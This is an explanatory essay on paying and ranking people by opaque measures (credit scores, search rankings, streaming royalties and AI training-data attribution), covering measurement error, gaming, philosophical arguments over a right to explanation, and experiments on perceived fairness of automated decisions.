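# Paying and ranking people by measures they cannot inspect: search ranking, credit scores, streaming royalties and AI attribution

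## What does it mean to pay people by a measure they cannot inspect?

Banks, search engines, music services and, more recently, AI companies use numbers calculated by computer to decide who gets credit, visitors or money. A lender turns a person's borrowing record into a score and uses it to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. Google ranks web pages, and those near the top get far more visitors than those further down. Spotify and similar services divide money among the owners of recordings and songs, largely by share of plays. Researchers and companies now propose to pay writers, artists and musicians according to how much their work influenced the output of AI models. In all four cases, the people affected see a result, such as a refusal, a position or a monthly sum, but little of what led to it.

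A *measurement algorithm* is a procedure that turns data about a person or a work into a score, a count or a share. An *allocation rule* turns that number into money, a loan, a position or a name in the credits. A measure is *opaque* if the people it affects cannot inspect it, because its owner keeps it secret, because reading it takes expertise they lack, or because nobody can follow it in detail. "Credit" has two meanings here, so *consumer credit* refers to borrowing and *recognition* to having one's name attached to a work.

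### From the thing worth rewarding to the money

Every such payment involves the same steps. The payer wants to reward or predict something, such as the usefulness of an article, and takes certain data as evidence of it. The measurement algorithm turns the data into a score, the allocation rule turns the score into an amount, and somebody sends the money.

Measures used to pay or rank people often go wrong because the quality worth rewarding usually can't be observed, so something else has to stand in for it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of American healthcare software that picks out the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Many of the models use the cost of a patient's care as evidence of need. But patients who were just as ill and had poorer access to doctors had cost less in the past, so a model could rate them as less needy even if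 all its arithmetic was correct. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, only 18% of the patients picked for the programme were Black. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes a similar case, in which an employer who uses past salary to measure an employee's quality carries existing gender and racial pay gaps into the score.

Britain's Universal Credit benefits system used accurate data, but its algorithm was faulty. Jacobs and Wallach, citing a Human Rights Watch report, explain that the system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that reached their account during a rolling one-month window. Two monthly wages of £1,000, arriving on 30 March and 29 April, could fall into one window, so the claimant appeared to earn £2,000 a month and lost benefits.

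Suppose a website has $100 a month to divide among three writers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and wants to reward them for how useful readers find their articles. The true figures for usefulness are 50, 30 and 20. The site pays each writer a share of the pool equal to their score divided by the sum of all the scores. *Sovereign Context Protocol* (2026), a proposal for paying creators whose content AI systems fetch, uses this formula. Its score adds up the fetches, weighting each one by the type of request and the size of the reply in bytes.

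| Link in the chain | What happens | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (no error) | Scores are 50, 30 and 20 | $50 | $30 | $20 |
| Target to data | Clicks, at 20, 30 and 50, stand in for usefulness | $20 | $30 | $50 |
| Data | The site files 20 of Ana's points under Ben's name | $30 | $50 | $20 |
| Measurement algorithm | A bug doubles Chloe's score | $41.67 | $25 | $33.33 |
| Allocation rule | The two highest scorers split the pool equally | $50 | $50 | $0 |
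| Payment | Ben's transfer goes to Chloe's bank account | $50 | $0 | $50 |

The bug in Chloe's score costs Ben $5, even though his own data and score are correct, because it raises the sum of the scores from 100 to 120. The site still pays out exactly $100, so its books balance and nobody there has a reason to notice. Ben wouldn't find the error by checking his own record either. This is a problem for *Sovereign Context Protocol*, which lists as an advantage that creators can verify their shares by inspecting their access logs. A creator's own log gives only the numerator of their share, because the denominator depends on everybody else's logs.

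The equal split between the top two is more a choice than a mistake, and people have proposed similar rules for AI. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, study one in which an outside "attributor" scores every training example for its influence on each small piece of generated text. The highest-scoring examples, up to a fixed number, get equal pay, and the rest get nothing. The attributor then does the measuring while the developer still controls the model being measured, so an author with a complaint may first have to work out whose part of the process failed.

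The payment rule also determines how much an imprecise score matters. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a music catalogue's true contribution to an AI model's output from the noisy estimate the platform uses to set payments. They found that two estimation methods can rank creators in much the same order but give them scores that differ by orders of magnitude. If one method scored the three writers 50, 30 and 20 and another scored them 90, 9 and 1, the ranking would be the same. If the site paid in proportion to the scores, Chloe would get $20 under the first method and $1 under the second. If the top two split the pool, she would get nothing under either.

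Unlike the $100, loans don't come out of a fixed pool, so when a wrongly low score denies an applicant a loan, no particular stranger gains it. Search results are more like the $100, since one page can only move up if another moves down. The reward also need not be money. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical writing assistant whose makers would name an author, and make a very small payment, whenever a suggestion came close to something rare and original in that author's work.

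### Why people cannot look inside

In *Through A Glass, Darkly* (2020), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, sorts the causes of opacity by their remedies. He points out that some systems are hard to understand only because a company keeps them secret. One example is COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on how likely they are to offend again. Defendants can see their scores, but the company treats the method as a trade secret. The remedy for secrecy is disclosure, under a court order if necessary.

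Other systems take specialist skill to read. The value-added models that many American school districts use to rate teachers come with documentation, and Jacobs and Wallach were able to write out the equations of one of them. But a teacher with a low rating could study those equations without learning what went wrong. An expert working on the teacher's behalf would help more than further disclosure, which would add little.

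Some machine-learning systems produce results that even their builders cannot explain. Chesterman's example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sodol in 2016 with strategies its programmers could not account for. Neither experts nor court orders can help in such cases. Chesterman's possible responses are to develop new kinds of explanation, accept that some machine decisions will go unexplained, or keep machines out of certain decisions altogether.

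These causes can occur together, and removing one may only expose the next. A court could make a company hand over a neural network, but the winning side would receive a very large file of numbers that would still be hard to interpret. Disclosure is nearly enough for a simple rule like the Universal Credit one, which takes one sentence to state and has a flaw that any claimant with a payslip could have spotted.

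### What the people affected can ask for

Suppose Ben gets his $25 and wonders about the amount. An *explanation* is an account of why a person got a particular result. For example, the site could tell Ben that his score was 30 out of a total of 120. *Contestation* means challenging the result as wrong before someone who can change it. Ben could do this by showing the site's accounts department that Chloe's score is double what it should be. *Recourse* means changing one's own situation to get a better result next time, without disputing this one. Ben could write more useful articles, which might raise his pay next month but would not fix the bug in Chloe's score.

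An *audit* is an examination of the measure by someone other than its operator, with stated access and a stated standard. An accountant who is allowed to see all three scores and checks that each payment matches the formula to the cent would catch the misdirected transfer. But the accountant would approve the payments based on Chloe's doubled score, since they match the formula. To catch the bug, the accountant would also need the data behind the scores.

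*Legitimacy* here means that those who allocate by the measure are justified in doing so and owe nothing further to the people affected. *Perceived legitimacy* means that the affected people regard the allocation as rightful, which researchers can find out with surveys and experiments. Political philosophers make the same distinction about governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* separates descriptive from normative concepts of legitimacy, and *Legitimacy as Affirmation* describes the descriptive sort as largely a matter of citizens' attitudes toward their state. An allocation can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. Ben may be content with $25 because he has never heard of the bug, and he may be furious about his $30 in a month when the site gets everything right.

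### Goodhart's law and the independent check

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that once people stand to gain from a measure, they start working on the measure, and it becomes a worse guide to what it stood for. Clicks may be fair evidence of usefulness while writers ignore them. When the site starts paying by the click, Chloe learns to write teasing headlines and her clicks go up, but her articles are no more useful than before. *Gaming* means raising one's score without having more of what the payer wants the score to measure. A scheme that weighted payments by bytes served, as *Sovereign Context Protocol* proposes, would give creators a reason to pad their files. Operators often say they keep a formula secret to prevent gaming, though it is far from obvious that secrecy does so.

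Jacobs and Wallach mention a study of dating websites which found that both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more. Those errors can be settled with a tape measure, which serves as an *independent check*, meaning a later fact or a separate count that a measure can be tested against.

When nobody can observe something directly, social scientists have two rough ways to check a measure of it, which Jacobs and Wallach call convergent and predictive validity. They can test whether the scores agree with another measure of the same thing that has already proved sound, or whether they predict a relevant fact that did not go into them. Both checks need evidence that is independent of the score. COMPAS counts a new arrest as a new offence, and its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that do the same, but that agreement would not reveal errors about people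 whom the police arrest wrongly or never catch. Repeating a measurement sometimes exposes a fault. A value-added model gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, and it is hard to believe that his teaching changed that much. A steady score proves less, since a measure can be wrong by the same amount every time.

Consumer credit has the best check of the four systems. A credit score is a forecast of whether a borrower will repay, and lenders eventually see whether the borrower did. The check works on groups of loans. If a score gives a 95% chance of repayment, one default does not refute it, but 200 defaults among a thousand loans with that score would. The check also misses people whom every lender refuses, because they never get the chance to prove the score wrong.

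Streaming services pay royalties based on plays, and someone with access to the logs can recount the plays. A recount can show whether the count was correct, but not whether plays are the right basis for payment or whether a person was listening.

No later fact shows whether a search ranking was correct. Of two people who type "back pain", one may want exercises and the other a surgeon, and they would not agree on a correct list. People tend to click results near the top, so the ranking partly shapes the click data that one would use to check it. A search company can hire people to judge the results, but a publisher on the second page may reasonably disagree with their opinion.

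For AI, the answer depends on how the model got the work. Some systems fetch articles while composing an answer, and the operator can log that. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to pay a blanket fee to the Internet Licensing Collective for content in its AI search engine, and the collective divides the money among publishers according to use. Deck (2026), in a Nieman Lab item on the deal, reports that the division takes into account, among other things, whether the system retrieved the text, displayed it, or named the publisher. These events can be counted, much like song plays, but counting them doesn't settle how much weight each should get. One of the collective's founders told Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, that the comparison with Spotify is limited because "a song is a song is a song" and web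 content varies. Running the model again without a fetched text directly tests whether that text made a difference. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) treats this test as the reference standard, but reports that with just two pieces of outside information it needed eight extra generations per answer. Pieces that matter only in combination would need more.

Training is much harder to check. A novel's true contribution to a model is the difference between what the model produces and what it would have produced had it never seen the novel. In an ordinary network, the only exact way to measure this is to train again from scratch without the book. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, did this for two tiny collections of handwritten digits, one of 256 images and one of 1,024, leaving out a single image each time, which took 1,282 models. *LoRIF*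 (2026) reports 2,550 training runs to test 50 examples on a small language model, because chance affects every run and the researchers had to repeat each removal 50 times. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, call retraining computationally prohibitive for large models.

Money might one day solve that, but Dai and Gifford also found a more awkward problem. They built an image model from which they could remove any artist's influence without retraining. When the model had learned from enough pictures, leaving out any one artist often made almost no difference to the image it produced. A perfect check might then put each artist's contribution close to zero, even though the model could have produced nothing without the artists as a group.

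## What could justify a hidden measure to the people it ranks or pays?

Suppose the website that pays Ana, Ben and Chloe fixes its bug, and its scores now match the usefulness of their articles exactly. Ben gets the right $30 a month, but he still can't see how the site calculates it. Some philosophers think the site's owners owe him nothing more. Others think nobody should decide what happens to other people by a method those people can't examine, however good its results are.

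### Power and publicity

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, starts from power, meaning the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. A company that decides what thousands of writers earn has power over them. Lazar's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Unless something of overwhelming importance is at stake, people may exercise power only for good ends, in the right way, and with a right to do so.
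2. People exercise power in the right way, and with a right to do so, only if the community can find out that they do.
3. The community can find that out only if the powerful can explain how they decide.
4. So people who exercise power through a hidden measure must be able to explain it to the community.

The "right way" to exercise power includes limits on the powerful, public rules that they apply to everyone alike, and a means of challenging or replacing them. Lazar calls this procedural legitimacy, which is only part of what legitimacy has meant so far. The right to exercise power comes from the people subject to it, who usually authorise it through democratic politics.

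The argument depends mostly on step 2. Lazar imagines a town that picks 1,000 residents at random to enforce its litter rules, tells each of them privately and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish, you can't check that the order comes from a real constable, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give any of them authority. That seems right, but the example is about who holds the job. A constable with a badge would have authority even if the town kept its selection software secret. Lazar's argument from equality does extend to methods, because it holds that people who can't find out whether the powerful treat them as equals are not on an equal footing with them. A sceptic could reply that not knowing whether a butcher's scales are accurate isn't the same as getting less meat than you paid for.

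Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the individual. An explanation has to satisfy a reasonably competent citizen, but they needn't give one for every decision. If publishing a formula would let people game it, the company can explain it privately to the public's representatives.

Ben might get little out of this. An inspector could learn what the site's rule is, who chose it and whether it applies to all three writers alike, without Ben finding out why he got $25 in a bad month. But the inspector would also ask whether an equally good method would have given a very different result, because Lazar counts that kind of fragility as a defect, and it can be a serious one when the result sets someone's pay. In the earlier example, Chloe's pay was $20 or $1 depending on the scoring method. If the site had picked between the methods arbitrarily,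 she would have a complaint even though nobody had made a mistake.

### Speaking up for oneself

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for finding poorly performing teachers, and used its output in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain the results. After the city fired some of her colleagues, Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how it could justify evaluating people by a measure it couldn't explain.

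Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that Bax was asking for something the city owed its teachers. The argument has these steps:

1. People have a weighty interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which means having a say in the rules, planning their lives by them and getting mistakes corrected.
2. They need it most in hierarchical institutions that they can't avoid, because these either coerce them or hand out things they can't reasonably do without.
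3. Opaque decisions threaten that interest, and nothing protects it as well as explanations do.
4. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

To limit the burden of explanation, Vredenburgh asks only that people learn the rule in outline, the reasons for it, and what generally leads to the results it rewards, rather than receive a full account of each decision. An Australian case suggests that this can be enough. The government looked for people who had been overpaid benefits using a program that calculated their fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly. Seasonal workers who learned of this averaging rule could see why their debt notices were wrong without having their individual files explained.

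One objection is that people need evidence of unfairness more than they need reasons. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skill jobs and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence wouldn't have known what to do with it. Vredenburgh therefore wants institutions to provide experts free of charge as well as reasons.

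This would help Ben more than Lazar's inspector would. If the site told him that it pays in proportion to usefulness points because it wants to reward articles that help readers, he could argue for another rule or write more helpful articles. He still wouldn't find the bug, because the rule would describe what the site meant to do, not what its software did that month. A free expert might find it. In the month of the bug, Ana's pay and Ben's both fell by exactly one sixth, so an expert who heard from both of them would suspect the total rather than their articles. But an excellent month for Chloe could also have lowered their pay, so the expert would have to see her data too.

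Explanations can also give the site power over Ben. In *Beyond Transparency*, Zeynep Pamuk criticises "counterfactual" explanations, which tell people what they would have had to change to get a different result. Pamuk, writing about government, argues that parents whom a child-protection program has marked as high-risk would follow almost any advice it gave about keeping their child, whether or not it made sense to them, and that this would give the state power over their private lives. Likewise, if the site told Ben that three more articles on home repair would bring him $35, he would probably write about home repair. Pamuk would rather have officials defend the whole system, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, by standards the public has set through politics.

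Vredenburgh's version avoids part of this problem, because Ben would learn what makes articles useful, not what changes his score. But if the score depends on something other than usefulness, he could apply what he learned and earn no more than before.

### Is there a right at all?

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They consider a right to have a particular official decision explained, a right based on the idea that political power needs reasons the public can accept, and a right to an account of a whole automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what its defenders want.

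All of these complaints could apply to Ben. If an accountant with access to the site's data already corrects every error, an explanation adds nothing. If the score comes from a network with millions of parameters, there may be no true account of it that he could read. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, similarly argues that the reasons for wanting explanations call for something hard, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. The site would also catch the $5 bug more easily by recalculating its scores than by writing to Ben, since a letter correctly telling him that he had 30 points out of 120 would have told him nothing about the bug.

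Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of a right to an explanation demand more of automated decisions than of other policies that rest on science. A town that bans building on a flood plain may rely on a hydrologist's model that few landowners could follow, and hardly anyone thinks this violates the landowners' rights. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

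How rare those cases are depends on what other safeguards exist. Washington's teachers, for example, had nobody to ask. If a competent auditor checks the measure, an individual right to an explanation may well be unnecessary, but then somebody must have a duty to appoint the auditor. Auditors also choose when and where to look, whereas an explanation can prompt the person with the most reason to search for errors to do so.

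A hidden measure might also wrong people even if they have no right to an explanation. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe the people they judge a duty of consideration, which covers both what decision-makers know and how they act. They argue that automated systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate this duty. If the site's owner pays Ben whatever amount the system calculates, with no idea whether it reflects his work, the owner may be violating that duty, and sending Ben an explanation afterwards wouldn't put that right.

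### Showing that the result is correct

Other philosophers agree that people deserve reasons, but think that descriptions of the system are the wrong reasons to give, because how a program reached a result is a separate question from what makes the result correct. For example, a patient with late-stage cancer might value meals with his community above extra years of life. A program recommends palliative care over chemotherapy, partly because of his ethnic group, which happens to correlate with what matters in his case. The recommendation is right for him, but learning that the program used his ethnicity wouldn't help him see why, and it might put him off good advice.

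On this view, people want to know how a system works because they want fair treatment, the ability to plan, a chance to object and grounds for trust, and a demonstration that the decision meets the proper standard would provide all of these more reliably. Under the proposal, one program, possibly opaque, makes a recommendation and another writes the argument for it. A human decision-maker then reads the argument and can reject the recommendation.

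The argument could hide the real basis of the decision. Suppose a bank turns down a black applicant with a credit score of 680, saying that it requires 720, but turns down similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so no single rejection letter would look wrong. Defenders of the proposal answer that an auditor could compare the letters and find the contradiction.

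They also accept a more awkward result. Suppose the bank's stated threshold is 700, the program secretly uses 710 for Indian applicants, and by luck no Indian applicant scores between the two. They would call the bank's procedure fair, because the banker decided every case by the stated rule. Lazar's demand for robust decisions suggests it was unfair, since the next Indian applicant might have scored 705 and been rejected. The disagreement is about whether fairness depends only on how applicants were treated or also on how they would have been treated if their scores had been different.

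The proposal suits loans because a banker can compare the argument with the applicant's file and judge it by a known purpose, repayment. It is harder to apply to Ben's pay. Whether $30 is correct depends on how useful his articles are compared with Ana's and Chloe's, which nobody can observe directly. A program could defend $30 and $25 equally fluently. Defenders of the proposal expect an expert to notice the flaws in an argument for a wrong result, but the expert can't do that without some independent idea of the right answer. The proposal also relies on a person reading each argument, and a service that pays a million people a month won't employ anyone to do that.

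### Whether people must be able to take part

John Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, approaches opacity from democratic theory. *Algocracy* is Danaher's word for a system of government in which algorithms organise the data behind decisions and so limit how people can act within it. The argument is short:

1. A legitimate procedure for public decisions must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
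2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for both.
3. So that reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher separates this concern from privacy. A government could collect everyone's data with their full consent and still decide by methods nobody can follow. People have to be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses, not just know its general purpose, such as finding likely tax evaders.

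But Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should give up such systems. They may be more accurate than officials, and less biased if built carefully. Danaher treats opacity as a loss to weigh against these gains, and doubts that any single remedy can keep people in the process and preserve the benefits.

A reply to Danaher, *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes rule by algorithm illegitimate only when it leads to further violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. The paper adds that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant sense, so standards meant for human rulers may not apply to them. The first point is also a fair challenge to Lazar, since it treats secrecy as a cause of wrongs rather than a wrong in itself. The second does little to justify Ben's site, because its owners chose the rule,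 send the money, and are as subject to duties as anyone else.

Danaher's argument is also about public decisions that coerce people. Pay set by employers and publishers has never needed workers' participation to be legitimate, though many people think workers should have a say. So the demand that Ben understand his pay applies more easily to a private site than the demand that he help set it.

### Doctors, juries and laboratories

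People often defer to judgements that they can't follow. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors can explain. If that choice is sensible, it isn't obvious why a pay score should need more justification than a treatment does.

Lazar replies that medicine has three features that many hidden measures lack. Researchers can test a treatment in trials, patients have good grounds to trust doctors in a well-run health system, and doctor and patient want the same outcome. Ben's site can't test its scores in a trial, because nobody has a true figure for usefulness to compare them with. The owners' interests may also differ from his. With a fixed pool of $100, they have no reason to favour one writer over another unless they own some of the articles. If they could keep whatever they didn't pay out, they would make more money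 by giving low scores.

Juries normally give no reasons for their verdicts, but the charge, the evidence, the judge's instructions and the rules for choosing jurors are public, and a higher court can overturn a conviction. Only the jury's deliberations are secret. A hidden score usually conceals the evidence and the rule as well, so a company that wanted to defend its score by comparing it to a jury's verdict would have to disclose nearly everything else.

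Human experts don't always judge better than formulas. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) describes a 1943 study of 162 American college freshmen, where a formula using only school rank and an aptitude score predicted grades slightly better than the college's counsellors did. The counsellors also had interviews and personality tests, yet they gave too much weight to the same two facts. Rejecting the formula as impersonal and trusting a counsellor instead would have been a mistake.

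The same work proposes a rule for when good results are enough to justify using a tool. If the tool estimates something other than what the person will do, such as whether two DNA samples match, its accuracy and the spread of its errors are enough to decide whether to use it. In one American murder case, the defence objected that the DNA software was proprietary, and the appeal court replied that scientists can validate a program without seeing its code. But if a tool predicts the person's own conduct, accuracy is not enough, because people should have a fair chance to avoid a burden by choosing well. The decision-maker has to know which facts produced the prediction, and may use it only if those facts are the person's own past actions and the person could have found out what they might lead to.

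This rule has an odd effect on loans and pay. Lenders can check a credit score against repayment, but because the score predicts what the borrower will do, they would need reasons as well as accuracy. A score that was lowered because of a brother's debts would fail however well it predicted repayment. Accuracy would be enough for Ben's score, because it concerns articles he has already written, but that accuracy can't be checked. DNA software can be tested on samples of known origin, but there are no articles whose usefulness is already known.

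### When the allocator is a company

Governments have to justify themselves to everyone they rule, but a company can say that Ben signed a contract, that nobody owes him a market for his articles, and that he can leave if he dislikes the terms. Within limits, this is a good defence. A patron who sends Ben $30 because she enjoys his writing doesn't have to explain her reasons to anyone, and Lazar makes an exception for gifts of that kind.

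Lazar distinguishes companies that only operate with the community's permission, as most businesses do, from companies that govern on its behalf, for instance by enforcing copyright law online. Companies that govern have to meet much the same standards as a public agency. Ordinary businesses still have to be able to show that they have the community's permission to exercise their power, but the full procedural standards may not apply to them. A music service dividing royalties looks more like an ordinary business. A search engine that determines which health advice most people see is harder to classify.

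The contract gives Ben a reason to ask for some openness. He agreed to a share in proportion to usefulness, not to whatever number the software produced. When the bug cut his share by $5, the site broke its promise without either side knowing. If neither Ben nor anyone acting for him can check his share, he can't tell whether the site has kept the agreement. The owners could add a clause making their figure final, but then Ben would be agreeing to any figure, and the clause would bind him fairly only if he could easily have refused it.

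Kim and Routledge (2021) argue in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* that informed consent is not a single completed transaction, particularly when a business puts data to a secondary use. Ben's agreement to a score that sets his pay wouldn't cover a later decision to drop writers with low scores. One person also can't consent for another. Lazar makes this point about people who share data that reveals things about others. It also applies to payments from a fixed pool, because Ana's acceptance of a new formula can't make it fair to Ben, whose share it also changes.

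The less other sites would pay Ben, the less his freedom to leave protects him from underpayment. Suppose his articles are worth $30 a month and another site would pay him $28. His present site can then underpay him by up to $2 before he would gain by moving. If the only other site reaches a tenth of his readers and would pay $3, his present site can underpay him by up to $27. He may sign the same contract in either case, but in the second his signature is much weaker evidence that he finds the terms acceptable.

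Hidden measures weaken this protection even where there are plenty of sites. To compare offers, Ben would have to know how each site would score the same articles, and he can't find out without moving. Leaving also achieves little when the alternatives share a measure. For example, an applicant who goes from one bank to another gets the same answer if both rely on the same credit score. Vredenburgh suggests that explanations of any one set of criteria would matter less in a society that required banks to use several scoring models.

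Lazar sees something unfair in a platform defending itself by pointing to a decent alternative. If a careful platform pays for inspections and appeals and a careless one doesn't, the careless one can say its users chose it freely only because the careful one exists. The careless platform benefits from its rival's spending and can undercut it on price.

Companies sometimes answer such complaints by setting up their own review bodies. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Gilad Abiri, 2026) discusses Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and publishes its reasons. Abiri, who is interested in perceived legitimacy, thinks such bodies can make a company's decisions less arbitrary without explaining why the company should hold so much power. An appeals desk at Ben's site could give him back his $5, but it could not explain why one firm gets to define usefulness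 for every writer who needs readers.

### What remains in dispute

None of these positions justifies a measure that fails at its purpose without anyone being able to find out. All of them require that like cases be treated alike and that a person be able to discover a wrong result and change it. They also allow some secrecy. Lazar would allow private explanations to representatives, Vredenburgh accepts rules in outline, and Danaher would weigh the loss of understanding against the benefits.

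These views disagree about a month in which Ben's $30 is correct and an independent accountant has confirmed it, but he still has no idea how the site calculated it. For those who care about correctness, a sound demonstration that $30 is the right amount is enough. Vredenburgh would say that Ben still can't plan his work or argue about the rule, and Lazar that the public must be able to see what gives the site the right to decide. Danaher's premises imply that something is still missing, even if the benefits outweigh the loss.

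The dispute matters most for loans, because repayment can eventually confirm a lender's scores. There may never be a similar check on how an AI company's revenue is shared. The method is then most of the evidence that a payment is correct, so even people who care only about correct payments have a reason to ask how it works.

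## What makes people accept a decision made by a score?

Ben will react to his $25 regardless of what philosophers conclude the site owes him. Researchers usually study such reactions by describing an automated decision to people, changing one detail at a time and asking how fair or legitimate it seems. Ratings tend to be higher when the decision is favourable, when there is a procedure such as an appeal, and when people understand the result. These effects are hard to separate outside an experiment, because the people who ask for explanations and file appeals are mostly the ones who lost.

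### Winning and losing

Mechanical Turk is an Amazon website where people do small online tasks for pay. Some workers hold a "Master" qualification that gives them access to better-paid tasks, and Amazon awards it using statistical models that workers can't inspect. In an experiment described in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), researchers told 590 American workers that an algorithm would use their work history to decide whether they qualified, but actually passed and failed them at random.

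Before hearing the result, each worker read a description of the algorithm. Some read that it made mistakes about 6% of the time for every group. Others read that its error rate was 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, with similar gaps by race. The workers then rated the process on a seven-point scale. They thought the version with equal error rates was fairer, but passing or failing affected their ratings more than the bias did. Selfishness may not fully explain this. Of the 579 workers whose answers the researchers kept, 426 had expected to pass, and someone who is sure of her own work can reasonably take a fail as a sign that the algorithm is bad.

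In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions*, Gemalmaz and Yin (2022) gave people the chance to leave. Players ran an imaginary small business, belonged to a red or a blue group, and could apply to a bank for a loan in each of up to ten rounds. Applying cost 50 coins and getting the loan brought in 100. In one version, the bank's AI approved 70% of applications from players with high credit scores and 30% from those with low ones, whatever their group. In the other, it approved 90% and 40% for red players, but 50% and 20% for blue players. On average, a red player with a high score gained 40 coins a round in this version, while a blue player with the same score broke even.

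Whether players stayed with the bank depended mainly on their own chances of getting a loan. Players with high scores stayed longer than players with low scores, but they didn't rate the bank as any fairer. The fairness ratings depended much more on whether the AI favoured the player's own group than on whether it treated the two groups alike. So when a company cites its loyal users as evidence of fairness, those users may be staying only because it pays them better than the alternatives.

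People also rate a system lower when somebody else loses, so self-interest isn't the whole explanation. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) ran nine surveys, each with roughly 400 to 540 Americans. Respondents read short stories in which a program chose adverts or songs, took down a video, picked whom to hire or settled an insurance claim. They then rated how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate, from −100 to +100. In the survey that varied only the type of decision and its outcome, a bad outcome for the person in the story lowered the rating by 44 points.

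### Having a procedure

Martin and Waldman also told some respondents that the person could appeal to a review board, or that the program had partly relied on the person's race. The average ratings were:

| What the story mentioned | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome only | 33 | −4 |
| Outcome and a right of appeal | 36 | 18 |
| Outcome and use of race | −34 | −44 |
| Outcome, use of race and a right of appeal | −25 | −33 |

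A right of appeal made little difference to people reading about a good outcome, but it added 22 points for bad outcomes, closing about half the gap between the two. That gain probably overstates the effect of an appeal, because the comparison stories mentioned no procedure. In the survey that varied outcomes and procedures together, an appeal added 8 points compared with only telling the person that a computer had decided. A yearly independent audit added 3, a professional hired to oversee the program made no difference, and an impact assessment subtracted nearly 5.

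A Dutch experiment on loans gave a similar result. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, a doctoral thesis (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), describes how 267 people read about Kim, whose bank had turned down a loan application. In some versions Kim could not object. In others Kim could send new information for the same system to reconsider, or ask a new person to decide afresh. Participants rated the procedure on a scale from −3 to 3, and rated it clearly fairer when Kim could object in either way. In some versions a bank employee also checked the cases the algorithm was unsure about, but this had no detectable effect.

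The largest of these experiments is about hiring, where rejection also costs people income. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two imaginary hiring systems, eight times each. People were 28.5 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants rather than 30%. Giving a human the final decision raised the chance of choosing a system by about 27 points, human re-review after a rejection by 15.6, the option of a human evaluation from the start by 12.9, an explanation by 12.8 and a bias audit by 6.8.

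Wang and colleagues tested whether people value appeals only because appeals fix mistakes. If so, people should value an appeal more when the system makes more mistakes. With 100 qualified applicants, a perfect appeal would correct 30 wrongful rejections at the highest error rate and 10 at the lowest. But the value people put on an appeal barely changed with the error rate, and the data ruled out a change of more than three percentage points. People may want a hearing for its own sake, as a sign that someone takes them seriously. They may also doubt that an employer whose system makes so many mistakes would run a good appeal. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

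The findings on human involvement look contradictory, since it mattered more to the job seekers than any chance to appeal but made no difference to the people reading about Kim. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the humans had different jobs. In their study, humans made the decision, while the bank's employee only supervised a program. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a later Dutch experiment, found that human involvement can improve perceived fairness, and that people also care who the decision-makers are, what type of model they use and where its data come from.

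There is less evidence about rankings. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) reports on interviews at Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to borrowers. Participants who discussed whether the order of loans was fair kept returning to autonomy, weighing letting lenders search a wide range of loans against having Kiva pick a few for them. But this autonomy is the lender's, and a borrower whose loan appears far down the list has no similar control.

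### Understanding the result

Half the participants in the Dutch loan experiment read an explanation of why the bank had refused Kim, which listed how much each fact had counted for or against the application and what would have changed the answer. The explanation greatly improved their ratings of the information Kim received but had little effect on their ratings of the procedure. A one-point difference in the procedure rating went with a difference of 0.87 in overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for the information rating. The same people gave all the ratings at one sitting, so this doesn't prove that procedure causes the overall judgement, but it suggests that explaining a refusal is a weak substitute for letting people do something about it.

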